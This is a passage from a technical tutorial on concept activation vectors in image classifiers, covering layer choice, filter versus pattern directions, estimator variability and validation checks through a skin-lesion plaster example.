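Network Dissection found that detectors for colours and textures dominated the early layers, while detectors for objects and their parts became common in the last convolutional layers. Randomly rotating the axes of a layer's activation space sharply reduced the number of detectors. Such a rotation does not affect how well the best linear probe performs, because the probe's weights can be rotated in the same way. Network Dissection therefore shows which concepts line up with single channels, but it can miss a concept whose direction combines many channels.

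Probes for concepts gave a similar order. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the linear classifier behind each CAV sorted new images at different layers. Colours were easy to read throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. A linear classifier could mainly read more concepts as depth increased, so it is misleading to say that simple concepts are in early layers.

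Small sets of examples can't reliably show which of two layers is better when their accuracies are close, though. Kim and colleagues held back a test set a third the size of the training set, so 30 pictures of a concept and 30 negatives would leave 15 test images. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score about 10 percentage points too high or too low on 15 images.

### Position, size and pose

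Unlike the summed strip, later layers of a network can keep track of where an object is. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) recorded from the visual areas of monkeys looking at objects in front of natural backgrounds. Linear readings of the object's position, size and pose were more accurate from the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, than from earlier areas. A neural network model showed the same pattern across its layers.

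The two results are compatible. The strip had no background, so the position of a spot was easy to read once the threshold had removed the noise. In a cluttered photograph, an object's position can be read only after the network has distinguished the object from everything else, which takes several layers. VGG-16 also still has a 7 × 7 grid of positions after the fifth pooling, which is enough to locate a plaster roughly.

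*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) studied the shape of activations. An object manifold is the set of activation vectors that one object produces across all the conditions in which it might appear. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate up to two randomly labelled points per dimension. It can separate fewer manifolds per dimension, because it has to keep all the views of each object on the same side. In trained convolutional networks, the number of separable manifolds per dimension increased with depth. The manifolds also became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated with each other.

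This supports using later layers to read a concept, but supports using them to add or remove one less directly. In layer A of the earlier four-picture example, a hyperplane separated squares from circles perfectly, although no single vector turned one into the other.

### Newer networks

The experiments described so far date from 2016 to 2020. Since then, transformers have replaced convolutional networks in most image models. A transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of one such model in turn. They used a version of DINOv3 further trained to recognise individual gorillas, by moving images of the same animal closer together in the output space and images of different animals further apart. Its training included no labels for sex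 or age.

At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all patches and trained probes for "male or female" and "adult or not". They tested the probes on gorillas excluded from both probe and recognition training. The probes distinguished both concepts better in later layers, with a peak AUC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. The AUC reached 1.00 on the training animals, so the training score was a poor guide to performance on new ones. The sex probe was trained on 46 adults and tested on 21 others, a small sample for such a test despite the thousands of photographs.

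The original DINOv3 separated the sexes about as well as the version trained further on gorillas. But the extra training changed the sex direction. The cosine similarity between the two versions' directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Probes trained on one version worked well on the other in most layers and failed mainly near the output. By analogy, someone studying the skin-lesion classifier should compute a plaster CAV from that classifier rather than from the ImageNet VGG-16 it started as, especially for late layers.

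Layer numbers can mislead when a model consists of several networks. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3, a model that processes text and images, and constructed an image whose activations pointed in the same direction. Even at layer 1, another model recognised the intended animal in more than half of the animal images when given the category. But layer 1 here belongs to the language part of Gemma 3, which receives images only after a separately trained vision network has processed them, so the result doesn't suggest that objects are readable in the first layer of VGG-16.

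### Two sweeps for artifacts in VGG-16

While the studies so far concerned concepts in general, Anders and colleagues tried two ways of finding the best layer for artifacts in an ImageNet version of VGG-16.

In one experiment, they clustered relevance maps from several depths, from the input to layer 10, and computed the separability score at each depth. They varied the number of clusters from 2 to 32 and reported the results for three classes.

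| Class | Layer with the highest score | Most distinct clusters at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 (input) | The same rendered laptop lid, always from one angle |
| Mountain bike | 0 (input) | A grey border with a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | 4 | Ordinary swimming trunks, then men's bare upper bodies in third place |

The peak at layer 4 for "swimming trunks" is weak evidence about where the network represents the artifact, because the ordinary pictures may be what stood out at that layer. The score also describes groups of relevance maps, so a probe might detect the artifact best at another layer.

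In the other sweep, they tried to make the network ignore an artifact. They trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data, on 100 of the ImageNet classes while mixing the artifact's CAV into the activations of randomly chosen images, so that the artifact was no longer associated with one class. They did this at layers 0, 4 and 10 for four artifacts, then measured the accuracy with the same CAV mixed into every validation image. The accuracy was highest at the input for a pattern of puzzle pieces in the class "jigsaw puzzle", and at layer 10 for the mannequin heads in the class "stole".

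Anders and colleagues conclude that more complex artifacts are best handled in deeper layers, but their comparison between layers isn't quite fair. Each layer had its own test, because the CAV added at layer 10 is a different disturbance from the one added to the pixels. The extra training also left all layers up to the chosen one unchanged, so the whole network could adapt when the input was chosen, but only the layers after layer 10 could when that layer was chosen. For one of the four artifacts, a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the accuracy test looked good, but the relevance maps for the best-performing layer showed that the training hadn't properly reduced the influence of the whole pattern, probably because the CAV had failed to capture it.

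They also suppressed six artifacts without retraining and compared the relevance maps at layers 4 and 10. Suppression looked better at layer 4 for the laptop lid, grey border and rounded corners, and at layer 10 for the mannequin heads, coloured pattern and upper bodies. If the better layer were random for each artifact, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six matching the expected pattern. But the researchers judged both the maps and the artifacts' complexity by eye.

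The three experiments cover seven artifacts in a single network, too few to establish a general rule. They also don't make clear what "complex" means. The lid, the border and the corners always cover the same pixels, unlike the other three. A plaster is a simple object, a bright patch with sharp edges, but its position and colour vary. Anders and colleagues got their best results for plasters at layer 10, whereas an early layer should suit them if visual complexity determined the best layer. How much an artifact varies from image to image may therefore be a better guide than how complicated it looks.

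### A procedure for comparing layers

No rule predicts the best layer, so the investigator has to compare several. For VGG-16, a reasonable start is to compare the pixels and the output of each of the five pooling steps, then the layers around the most promising one. Recording each layer by its name and grid size is safer than using its number, because "layer 10" can be ambiguous. The PyTorch library implements the convolutional part of VGG-16 as a list of 31 operations numbered from 0, and number 10 is the fifth convolutional layer, not the tenth.

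The next step is to split the photographs into a training set, a validation set for choosing the layer and a test set for the final result. All photographs of one patient belong in the same set. Nolting and colleagues had a related problem with polar bears. Two zoos in their data had only females, so a probe could tell the sex of a new bear from its enclosure. To prevent this, they held back whole zoos. The probe then separated the sexes perfectly, but the held-back set contained only two animals, and they treat the result as preliminary. For moles, the equivalent would be to hold back all photographs from one hospital.

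The separate test set matters because chance usually inflates the highest of many scores. Suppose all 13 convolutional layers detect plasters with a true accuracy of 90%, and the validation set has 100 photographs. Each score then has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 13 scores would average about 95%. In practice the layers tend to fail on the same photographs, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

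For the same reason, it helps to compare two layers photograph by photograph. Suppose layer 10 is right and layer 4 wrong on nine photographs, and the reverse is true on three. Equally good layers would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that layer 10 is better.

Two controls help to interpret the scores. The first is to train the probe on random labels, as in the earlier coin-flip example, which should give an accuracy of about 50% on new photographs. This control can also expose a faulty split if all photographs of one patient receive the same random label. An accuracy well above 50% would then mean that some patients appear in both the training and test sets and that the probe has learned to identify them.

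The other control is to repeat the sweep on a copy of VGG-16 with random weights, since random layers alone reduced the error on MNIST from 8% to 2%. If the classifier started from an ImageNet network, that network is also worth including. If probes at one layer detected plasters with an accuracy of 80% in the random network, 94% in the ImageNet network and 95% in the skin-lesion classifier, the layer would represent plasters well, but training on skin lesions would have contributed almost nothing to that. The result would also give no reason to think that the classifier relies on plasters.

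### Flattened or pooled activations

Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's grid into one long vector, while Nolting and colleagues average over positions. After the fifth pooling in VGG-16, the flattened vector has 25,088 numbers and the averaged one has 512. After the third pooling, they have 200,704 and 256.

Averaging treats all positions alike, which suits plasters, and it reduces the probe from 25,088 weights to 512, so the probe needs fewer examples. But it dilutes the signal from small objects. If a plaster raises a channel by 5 at two of the 49 positions, the average rises by only 10/49 ≈ 0.2, which variation in the skin elsewhere could hide. Taking the maximum over positions would preserve the full 5, but it would also respond to any other strong activation in that channel. The flattened vector is better for a watermark that is always in the same corner, because it records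 position.

Alain and Bengio suggest another way to reduce the number of activations, which is to give the probe the same random subset every time. They did this for Inception v3, whose first layers have a few million activations. A random subset keeps some information about position, but it may skip most of the places where a small plaster could appear.

The choice also affects the result of adding the CAV to a photograph's activations. A vector of 512 numbers has no position, so the simplest way to add it is at all 49 places, as if plasters covered the whole image. The flattened vector adds a faint plaster wherever the examples had one. Adding the 512 numbers only at chosen positions would come closer to putting one plaster in one place.

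How much position matters in a late layer depends on the network. Using computer-drawn birds, Pahde and colleagues mapped where in the last convolutional layer a change along a CAV would affect the class score. In VGG-16, the map for one type of CAV highlighted the relevant part, such as a wing or beak, but in ResNet-18 the effect spread over the whole 7 × 7 grid.

### The best layer for the purpose

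For detecting plasters, the best layer is the one with the highest accuracy on new photographs, or the smallest if several are about equally accurate. Testing whether a class score depends on a concept may require more than one layer. Kim and colleagues found that stripes influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while the influence of a race concept on the "ping-pong ball" score grew towards the output.

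Removing a concept instead requires a layer that represents it separately from the real evidence. For example, an early layer might have one unit for plasters and another for the visible features of a benign mole, while a later unit adds the two together.

| Photograph | Early layer | Later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mole without plaster | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Mole with plaster | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Melanoma without plaster | (0, 0) | 0 |
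| Melanoma with plaster | (2, 0) | 2 |

In ISIC 2019, plasters appear only in photographs of moles, and on moles the later unit detects them perfectly with a boundary at 3. A sweep would therefore rank the later layer as highly as the early one. But if we remove the plaster by resetting the later unit to 2, its value for a mole without a plaster, every photograph ends up at 2 and all melanomas look like moles. In the early layer, resetting the first unit to 0 removes the plaster from both kinds of lesion and changes nothing else. A layer can be too late for an intervention even when the plaster can still be read from it perfectly, and too early if plasters in different places do not yet share a direction.

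Real networks show similar differences. In experiments by Anders and colleagues, the upper bodies in "swimming trunks" pictures were most separable at layer 4, but suppression worked better at layer 10. The laptop lid was most separable at the input, but suppression looked more precise at layer 4 than at layer 10, the only two layers whose maps they compared.

In the gorilla study, Nolting and colleagues tested whether the sex direction controls the model's output by adding it to the activations at one layer and checking which other gorilla the model then ranked as most similar. Steering had a meaningful effect only from the middle layers on, and layer 9 best combined a strong effect with little damage to the representation. At a moderate strength, 24% of the images switched to a gorilla of the opposite sex, and fewer than 1% ended up outside the normal range of outputs. Random directions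 switched less than 4%. Age was almost as easy to read as sex, but steering it had little effect until the representation was already breaking down. The researchers attribute this to the tighter clusters that animals of the same age group formed in the output space.

For plasters in the skin-lesion classifier, relevance maps are more informative for choosing between layers 4 and 10 than adding the CAV or resetting the activations afterwards. Adding the CAV raised the mean probability of "melanocytic nevus" to 0.94 at both layers. Resetting the activations then brought the probability of the true class back to about 0.96 at either layer, but resetting along a vector will undo most of what was just added along it, whatever the vector represents. In the relevance maps for three example photographs, the layer 4 CAV responded partly to the mole itself, and suppressing it sometimes reduced the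 mole's influence along with the plaster's. The layer 10 CAV responded almost only to the plasters, and the mole gained influence after suppression.

Three photographs are little evidence for choosing a layer. Pahde and colleagues corrected another VGG-16 for plasters at an even deeper point, after the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers. To compare candidate layers directly, one could paste plasters onto photographs of melanomas, remove the plaster direction at each layer in turn, and measure how closely the class scores return to those of the original photographs. The removal should also leave the scores of photographs without plasters almost unchanged.

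## Estimating the concept direction

Each photograph, with or without plasters, produces one activation vector at the chosen layer of VGG-16. The investigator then uses the two sets of vectors to estimate a single direction. Some methods find the direction that best separates the two sets, while others find the direction in which the activations move when a plaster is present. These two directions can differ greatly, even with unlimited photographs.

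### Predicting the label or predicting the activations

Let *a*ᵢ be the activation vector of photograph *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the photograph shows a plaster and 0 if it doesn't. A filter CAV comes from predicting the label from the activations. Ridge regression, for example, chooses weights *w* and a constant *c* that minimise

Σᵢ (*t*ᵢ − *w* · *a*ᵢ − *c*)² + λ|*w*|²,

where λ sets the penalty on long weight vectors. The weights *w* are the CAV. Other linear classifiers use a different measure of error. An SVM ignores photographs that lie on the correct side of the boundary by a wide enough margin, and logistic regression maximises the probability it assigns to the correct labels. When Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs, they defined them as the normal to a separating hyperplane, so theirs are filter CAVs too.

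A pattern CAV comes from predicting the activations from the label. It is the vector *v* that, together with a constant vector *b*, minimises

Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ*v* − *b*|².

The prediction is *b* for every photograph without a plaster and *b* + *v* for every photograph with one. The single prediction that minimizes squared error over a group of vectors is their average. So *b* is the average activation vector without plasters, *b* + *v* is the average with them, and *v* is the difference of the two means. For graded labels, such as the share of the photograph that a plaster covers, the least-squares solution for each entry of *v* is the covariance of one unit's activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label.

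The pattern CAV treats each unit separately, whereas the weight a filter gives to one unit depends on all the others. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) traces this distinction to 2014 brain-imaging work by Haufe and colleagues. A filter is a backward model that recovers the concept from the measurements, and a pattern is a forward model that describes how the concept appears in them.

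*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out that if every photograph with a plaster is an edited copy of one without, the difference of means is the average change that the edit causes.

### How noise tilts a filter

Suppose a concept moves the activations of a two-unit layer by (1, 0). Lighting, which has nothing to do with the concept, moves them back and forth along (0.71, −0.71) with a variance of 1. There is also a little noise, with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The covariance matrix of the activations within each set is then

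*K* = [0.51, −0.50; −0.50, 0.51],

where the semicolon separates the two rows.

Lighting is the same on average in both sets, so the difference of means is (1, 0), the true concept direction. The best separating weights are given by *K*⁻¹Δ, the formula that also gave the best reading of the strip of pixels. Here they are proportional to (0.51, 0.50), about 44° from the concept direction.

On its own, the second unit's activation carries information about the lighting but none about the concept. Lighting raises one unit's activation by as much as it lowers the other's, so adding the two nearly cancels its effect. The filter therefore detects the concept very well, but it is a poor description of how the concept affects the activations.

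| | Difference of means | Best separating weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, scaled to length one | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| Angle to the concept direction | 0° | 44° |
| Distance between the two averages | 1.4 standard deviations | 7.1 standard deviations |
| Errors with a halfway boundary | 24% | 0.02% |
| Sensitivity if the gradient is (0, 1) | 0 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the class score depends only on the second activation, so its gradient is (0, 1). The concept doesn't affect that activation, so adding the concept doesn't change the score. But the filter CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.70, from which an investigator would wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept.

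The size of the error depends on the direction of the noise. Pahde and colleagues derive a formula for noise of this kind along (sin τ, cos τ). If the first weight is 1, the best second weight is

−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise common to all directions, here 0.01. The second weight is zero if the lighting moves the activations exactly parallel to the concept or exactly at right angles to it. In between, the filter can be up to 79° off, which happens when the two directions are only about 6° apart. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression favours the tilted weights over the true direction on average, and that an SVM does so when the sample is large enough.

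The estimated direction also depends on the scale of each unit. As in the earlier example of doubling one activation, a larger scale increases that unit's entry in the difference of means but reduces its weight in a logistic regression without a penalty. Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs often don't bring all units to a similar scale first.

A strong ridge penalty pulls the filter towards the pattern. It changes the direction in the same way as adding independent noise to every unit. In the example, noise with a variance of 1 reduces the angle between filter and pattern from 44° to 18°, and a variance of 10 reduces it to 3°. Anyone who reports a filter CAV should therefore also report the penalty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses a related method, continuum regression, to move from filter to pattern by changing one parameter. On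 Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images with land and water backgrounds, the results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern.

### Alignment and separation in VGG-16

To find out whether real networks have this problem, Pahde and colleagues needed images for which they knew the true direction. They prepared three datasets:

| Images | Classes | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 skin lesions | Eight diagnoses | A timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images |
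| X-rays of children's hands | Five age groups | Increased brightness in 20% of the images of one group |
| Computer-drawn birds (FunnyBirds) | Ten, each defined by one part | The defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape |

For each image, they computed the activations with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction for that image. For the birds, they removed the concept by replacing the defining part with a random one. They scored a CAV by its average cosine with these individual directions. A perfect estimate of the average direction can still score well below 1, because the individual directions differ. In the layer where changing a circle to a square shifted the activations by (4, 0) for red pictures and (0, 4) for blue ones, the best possible score is 0.71.

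They also measured separation with the AUC. The pattern CAV was better aligned with the true directions in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, but the SVM's filter CAV generally separated the images better. The worked example has the same trade-off, with an AUC of 0.84 for the true direction and nearly 1 for the filter. Other convolutional networks showed the same trend.

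Rescaling the activations first improved the filter CAVs, but the pattern CAV still did better. Pahde and colleagues also reduced the number of timestamp examples and added wrongly labelled ones. Wrong labels quickly made the filter CAVs worse but hardly affected the pattern CAV. The difference of means shows why. If 20% of the photographs labelled as showing a plaster are of ordinary moles without one, the shift in the earlier two-unit layer shrinks from (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2) but keeps the same direction.

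The researchers also applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the last convolutional layer of the timestamp network. The best of the resulting directions was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV, but not as close as the pattern CAV. However, they needed the true direction to identify the best one. Someone without it would have to inspect the candidates by eye.

These experiments suit the difference of means particularly well. The researchers added the timestamps and brightness changes to the images and chose the other parts of each bird at random, so little else would differ consistently between images with and without the concept. Real plasters, however, may appear more often with a particular clinic, camera or amount of hair.

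Pahde and colleagues recommend pattern CAVs for measuring a model's sensitivity to a concept and for correcting a model, because both tasks require the direction in which the concept moves the activations. They suggest that filter CAVs may be better for detecting the concept in a new image, as in a concept bottleneck model. Such a model scores an image on a list of named concepts and then classifies it from those scores alone. It therefore needs accurate scores, and its final classifier can compensate for a tilted direction.

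An investigator can use a filter to find the photographs that show a plaster and a pattern to remove the plaster's effect. It also helps to compare how well the two separate new photographs with plasters from those without. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which two sets overlap heavily along the difference of means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. The same happens in the worked example. The overlap alone doesn't show that the difference of means points in the wrong direction.

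### FastCAV and the cost of a direction

A difference of means takes a single pass through the activations. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average of all the activation vectors from the average for the concept images and scales the result to length one. This gives the same direction as the difference of means, because the overall average lies on the line between the average for the concept images and the average for the other images.

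In the FastCAV paper's tests, the method was 46 times faster than an SVM on average and up to 64 times faster. The last layer before classification in EVA-02-L/14, a large vision transformer, has 1,049,600 activations per image. Computing a CAV in that layer took about 6 seconds with FastCAV and 252 with an SVM.

Either FastCAV or an SVM would do for one plaster CAV, but the difference in speed matters when a study needs many. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed 48 textures through the 90 epochs of training a ResNet-50, using four layers and 100 sets of random images after each epoch, which makes about 1.7 million CAVs. At each method's average speed for this network, computing them one after another would take about three weeks with FastCAV and seven years with an SVM. The texture "wave" ranked first in the earliest block by how well its CAVs performed over training, but 32nd in the last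 block.

FastCAV was also about as accurate as the SVM on new images. It did better in 43.6% of cases and worse in 36.9%, and tied in the rest. The filter made far fewer errors in the worked example, but there we knew exactly how the units vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues had 60 concept images and 60 random ones, far too few to estimate all the covariances in layers that mostly had more than 100,000 activations.

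Fisher's linear discriminant estimates the covariances and applies *K*⁻¹Δ directly. It was less accurate than FastCAV in seven of the eight networks compared. In RegNetY, a very large convolutional network, its accuracy was 63%, against 97% for FastCAV.

With so few images, an SVM also behaves more like a difference of means. Its weights depend only on the support vectors, the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the random images were support vectors, so the SVM combined information from most of the examples. Averaged over the layers of each network, the cosine between the two methods' CAVs was between 0.81 and 0.90, which still corresponds to an angle of 26° to 36°.

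The accuracies of FastCAV and the SVM differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these cases. In one layer of the transformer ViT-B/16, however, the SVM classified 95% of new images correctly for one concept and FastCAV only 55%. The researchers think the activations varied much more in some directions than in others, as in the worked example.

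When there are more activations than examples, the filter may not have a definite solution. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts tested. Without a penalty, scaling up weights that separate the data always improves the fit, so no finite weights are best. Gradient descent still approaches a definite direction, the one an SVM would give, but the CAV depends on when training stops.

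Elisha and colleagues also chose the difference of means for their image explanations, citing earlier evidence that it is more robust to disturbances than a classifier.

### How the direction varies with the negatives

Positive examples are often scarce, but random negatives are easy to collect, and each new set of negatives gives a different CAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs from the same 60 concept images and 30 different sets of random images. The average cosine similarity between the resulting CAVs was 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV, depending on the network, and 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM.

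Part of this gap comes from randomness in the SVM's training. The choice of estimator must also matter, because in a smaller comparison, ridge and logistic regression gave values between those of the SVM and FastCAV in nearly all the networks.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate how fast this variation falls as the number of random negatives, *N*, grows. They keep the concept examples fixed, draw the negatives at random, and add up the variances of all the entries of the CAV. For a difference of means, this sum equals the total variance of the activations divided by *N*. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the sum is also proportional to 1/*N* for filter CAVs from logistic regression and SVMs when *N* is large.

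Their experiments used between 10 and 300 negatives. They fitted the results with curves of the form *A*/*N* + *B*, where *B* is the part that more negatives don't remove. The table shows the curves for an early layer of ResNet-50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

| Estimator | Fitted curve | At *N* = 10 | At *N* = 300 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 95% |
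| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 86% |
| SVM | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 37% |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variation falls roughly as 1/*N* for every estimator. This fits the difference of means well, but the SVM's variation in this layer barely falls after the first few dozen negatives. The remaining variation may come from the SVM's random training procedure. For a stable direction, they recommend using the difference of means with as many negatives as available compute allows. Scores based on the sign of a sensitivity can keep fluctuating even then, so they need a different strategy.

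A stable CAV can still be wrong, because all the repetitions share the same positive examples. In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 independent units, 50 photographs in each set gave a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. With 5,000 negatives and the same 50 positives, the cosine would rise to 0.82, and adding more negatives would barely improve it. Different sets of 5,000 negatives would then give almost identical CAVs, all with nearly the same error. Wenkmann and Garreau confirm in separate experiments that adding positive examples also makes the direction more stable. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 positive examples per concept.

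Sets of very unequal size also make accuracy misleading for filters, as *α-TCAV* (2026) warns. With 50 plasters and 5,000 negatives, a classifier that always predicts "no plaster" is right 99% of the time.

More negatives don't help if they are the wrong kind. If the negatives for "plaster" are everyday photographs, adding more only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CAV can depend strongly on which images serve as negatives, and that an attacker can exploit this.

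### When another concept accompanies the label

The lighting in the worked example was equally common in both sets. But if hair tends to appear with plasters, the difference of means tilts towards hair, and a filter may be closer to the true plaster direction.

For example, suppose a plaster moves the activations by (1, 0), hair moves them by (0, 1), and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.01 in each unit. If 80% of the plaster photographs and 20% of the others show hair, the difference of means is (1, 0.6), which is 31° from the plaster direction. Within each set, hair adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance of the second unit, for a total of 0.17. The best separating weights are therefore proportional to (1/0.01, 0.6/0.17), or about (100, 3.5), which is only 2° from the plaster direction. The filter gives the second unit little weight because it is an unreliable sign of a plaster.

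The filter works this well only because the two directions are at right angles. In the earlier layer, where a plaster moves the activations by (3, 4) and hair by (5, 0), the filter is close to (0, 1), which is 37° from the plaster direction. The difference of means, (6, 4), is only 19° from it. Neither estimator is always better when concepts are correlated.

An investigator with labels for hair can compute the difference of means separately for hairy and hairless moles and average the two results. In both examples, this gives the correct direction. But it requires photographs of every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional concept. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes, has about a trillion possible combinations.

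Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, use a different approach for such cases. In CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their pattern CAVs point in similar directions. The researchers adjust all the CAVs together to minimise

*L* = *L*(CAV) + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖².

The first term is the error of the pattern CAVs. The rows of *C* are the CAVs, so if each has length one, *CC*ᵀ is a table of the cosines between all pairs. *I* is the same table for CAVs that are all at right angles. Two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty, since the pair appears twice in the table. The number α sets the weight of the penalty, and the investigator can give more weight to chosen pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie". The classifier doesn't change.

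In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, 300 rounds of adjustment made the CAVs almost perpendicular on average, while their AUC fell only slightly. Results varied by concept, and in VGG-16 the AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A very large α made the directions perpendicular but useless for recognising the concepts. In the experiment that varied α, values between 0.0001 and 1 worked best and gave a slightly higher average AUC than training without the penalty.

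The researchers' measure of orthogonality is an average, so it can hide a pair of CAVs that are still closely aligned. If 40 CAVs are all perpendicular except for one pair with a cosine of 0.8, each CAV in that pair still scores 0.98 out of 1. It is therefore worth checking the important pairs individually.

The AUC is also a weak test of whether the directions are right, although Erogullari and colleagues use it as one. In the worked example, the direction that was 44° off had the higher AUC. Their tests of the directions' effects are more convincing. When they added the original "necktie" direction in a network that generates faces, some faces also gained a moustache or glasses. The adjusted direction added a necktie with fewer of these side effects.

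They also placed a timestamp on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared on half of the images with a timestamp but only 10% of the rest. The difference of means for "timestamp" must therefore contain 0.4 times the shift for the box, as well as a large share of the shift for blond hair. When the researchers subtracted the original direction from the activations of a VGG-16 trained to recognise blond hair, accuracy on clean images dropped sharply. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both clean images and images with timestamps.

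The penalty makes the estimated directions perpendicular even if the network's own directions are not. The true directions for plaster and hair in the earlier layer are 53° apart, so forcing the estimates to 90° would introduce an error of at least 18° in one of them, even if both were exact before. The method is therefore most useful when the overlap comes from the choice of examples. Pasting plasters onto images of hairy and hairless moles can test whether it does. If the resulting activation shifts point partly towards hair, the network's own directions overlap, and making the CAVs perpendicular would misrepresent them.

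### When one direction is not enough

For some concepts, the average shift in activations does not give a useful direction. Suppose photographs without the concept have activations at (0, 0), while one form of the concept moves them to (3, 0) and another to (−3, 0). If both forms are equally common, the difference of means is zero, and no single straight line separates photographs with the concept from those without it.

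A concept activation region, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, replaces the flat boundary with a curved one. It uses an SVM with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two activation vectors. One common choice is

*k*(*a*, *a*′) = exp(−|*a* − *a*′|²/2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The classifier adds up the similarities to positive examples and subtracts those to negative ones, with a weight for each example. With σ = 1 and equal weights, the reading in this case is about 0.99 for both forms of the concept and −0.98 without it, so a boundary at zero separates them.

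With a region, the direction that most increases the reading depends on the starting point. It is to the right at (1.5, 0) and to the left at (−1.5, 0). An investigator can still look for the small change that would make one photograph's activations look more like the concept, but this change differs from photograph to photograph, so there is no single concept vector to add to or subtract from all of them.

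Regions also take longer to compute. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples, so doubling the examples quadruples the time, whereas for CAVs it only doubles. The variation between random sets still falls roughly as 1/*N*. A kernel also adds another setting to choose, the width σ, and makes the boundary more flexible, so it can fit accidents of the training set. A few hundred photographs are already linearly separable in most layers of VGG-16, so a region is worth using only if it does better on new photographs.

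A concept can also be represented by a subspace, which allows several directions instead of one. For plasters, one could compute a difference of means for each colour and use all the directions that combinations of these vectors can produce. With edited pairs, one could collect the individual shifts and keep the few directions that account for most of their squared length. The position within the subspace can then indicate which form of the concept is present, as position in the plane containing the circle of weekdays did in the language models.

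This makes adding a concept more complicated, because we have to choose a point in the subspace instead of a distance along a line. Removing a concept can also remove others. In the layer where "square" moved red pictures by (4, 0) and blue ones by (0, 4), the two shifts span the whole layer, so removing them would leave nothing, not even the colour. In a larger layer of 512 units, removing a five-dimensional subspace takes away about 1% of a randomly chosen direction's squared length, on average, but concepts related to the plaster could lose much more.

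Before choosing a subspace, the investigator can compare the directions for blue and green plasters, using enough photographs of each to keep the random error small. If the cosine between the two directions is close to 1, a single direction describes both. If it is near zero, their average would be about 45° from each, and separate CAVs for blue and green plasters would be more accurate than one for "plaster".

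## Checking that the direction is the concept and that the model uses it

Each CAV is only an estimate, whether the investigator computes one for all plasters or separate ones for blue and green. It may point partly towards hair or a clinic's lighting, and even an accurate plaster direction may have no effect on the score for "melanocytic nevus". It makes sense to check first what the direction represents, because if it represents hair, testing whether the classifier uses it gives no evidence about plasters.

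### Sorting photographs by their reading

The quickest check is to sort photographs that weren't used to compute the CAV and look at the highest and lowest ranked. Kim and colleagues sort by cosine similarity, which is the reading divided by the length of the activation vector, so photographs with strong activations overall don't automatically come first. Sorting can reveal mistakes, such as their "CEO" direction ranking pinstripes highest.

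The middle of the ranking can be informative too. Nolting and colleagues sorted gorillas by their average reading along the sex direction, scoring each animal with a probe trained on all the others. Most silverbacks (fully mature males) were at one end and most adult females at the other. Blackbacks, maturing males that people also find hard to tell from females, were in between. A direction that only tracked camera location would be unlikely to produce this order.

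Sorting tests only how well a direction detects the concept. In the earlier two-unit layer with varying light, the filter CAV was 44° from the true direction and would have sorted photographs better than the true direction. Sorting also can't separate two concepts that always appear together. If every plaster in the collection lies on hairy skin, plasters will come first even if the direction represents hair. The investigator needs photographs that show one concept without the other, such as hairy moles without plasters and plasters on hairless skin.

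### Pictures and maps of what the CAV responds to

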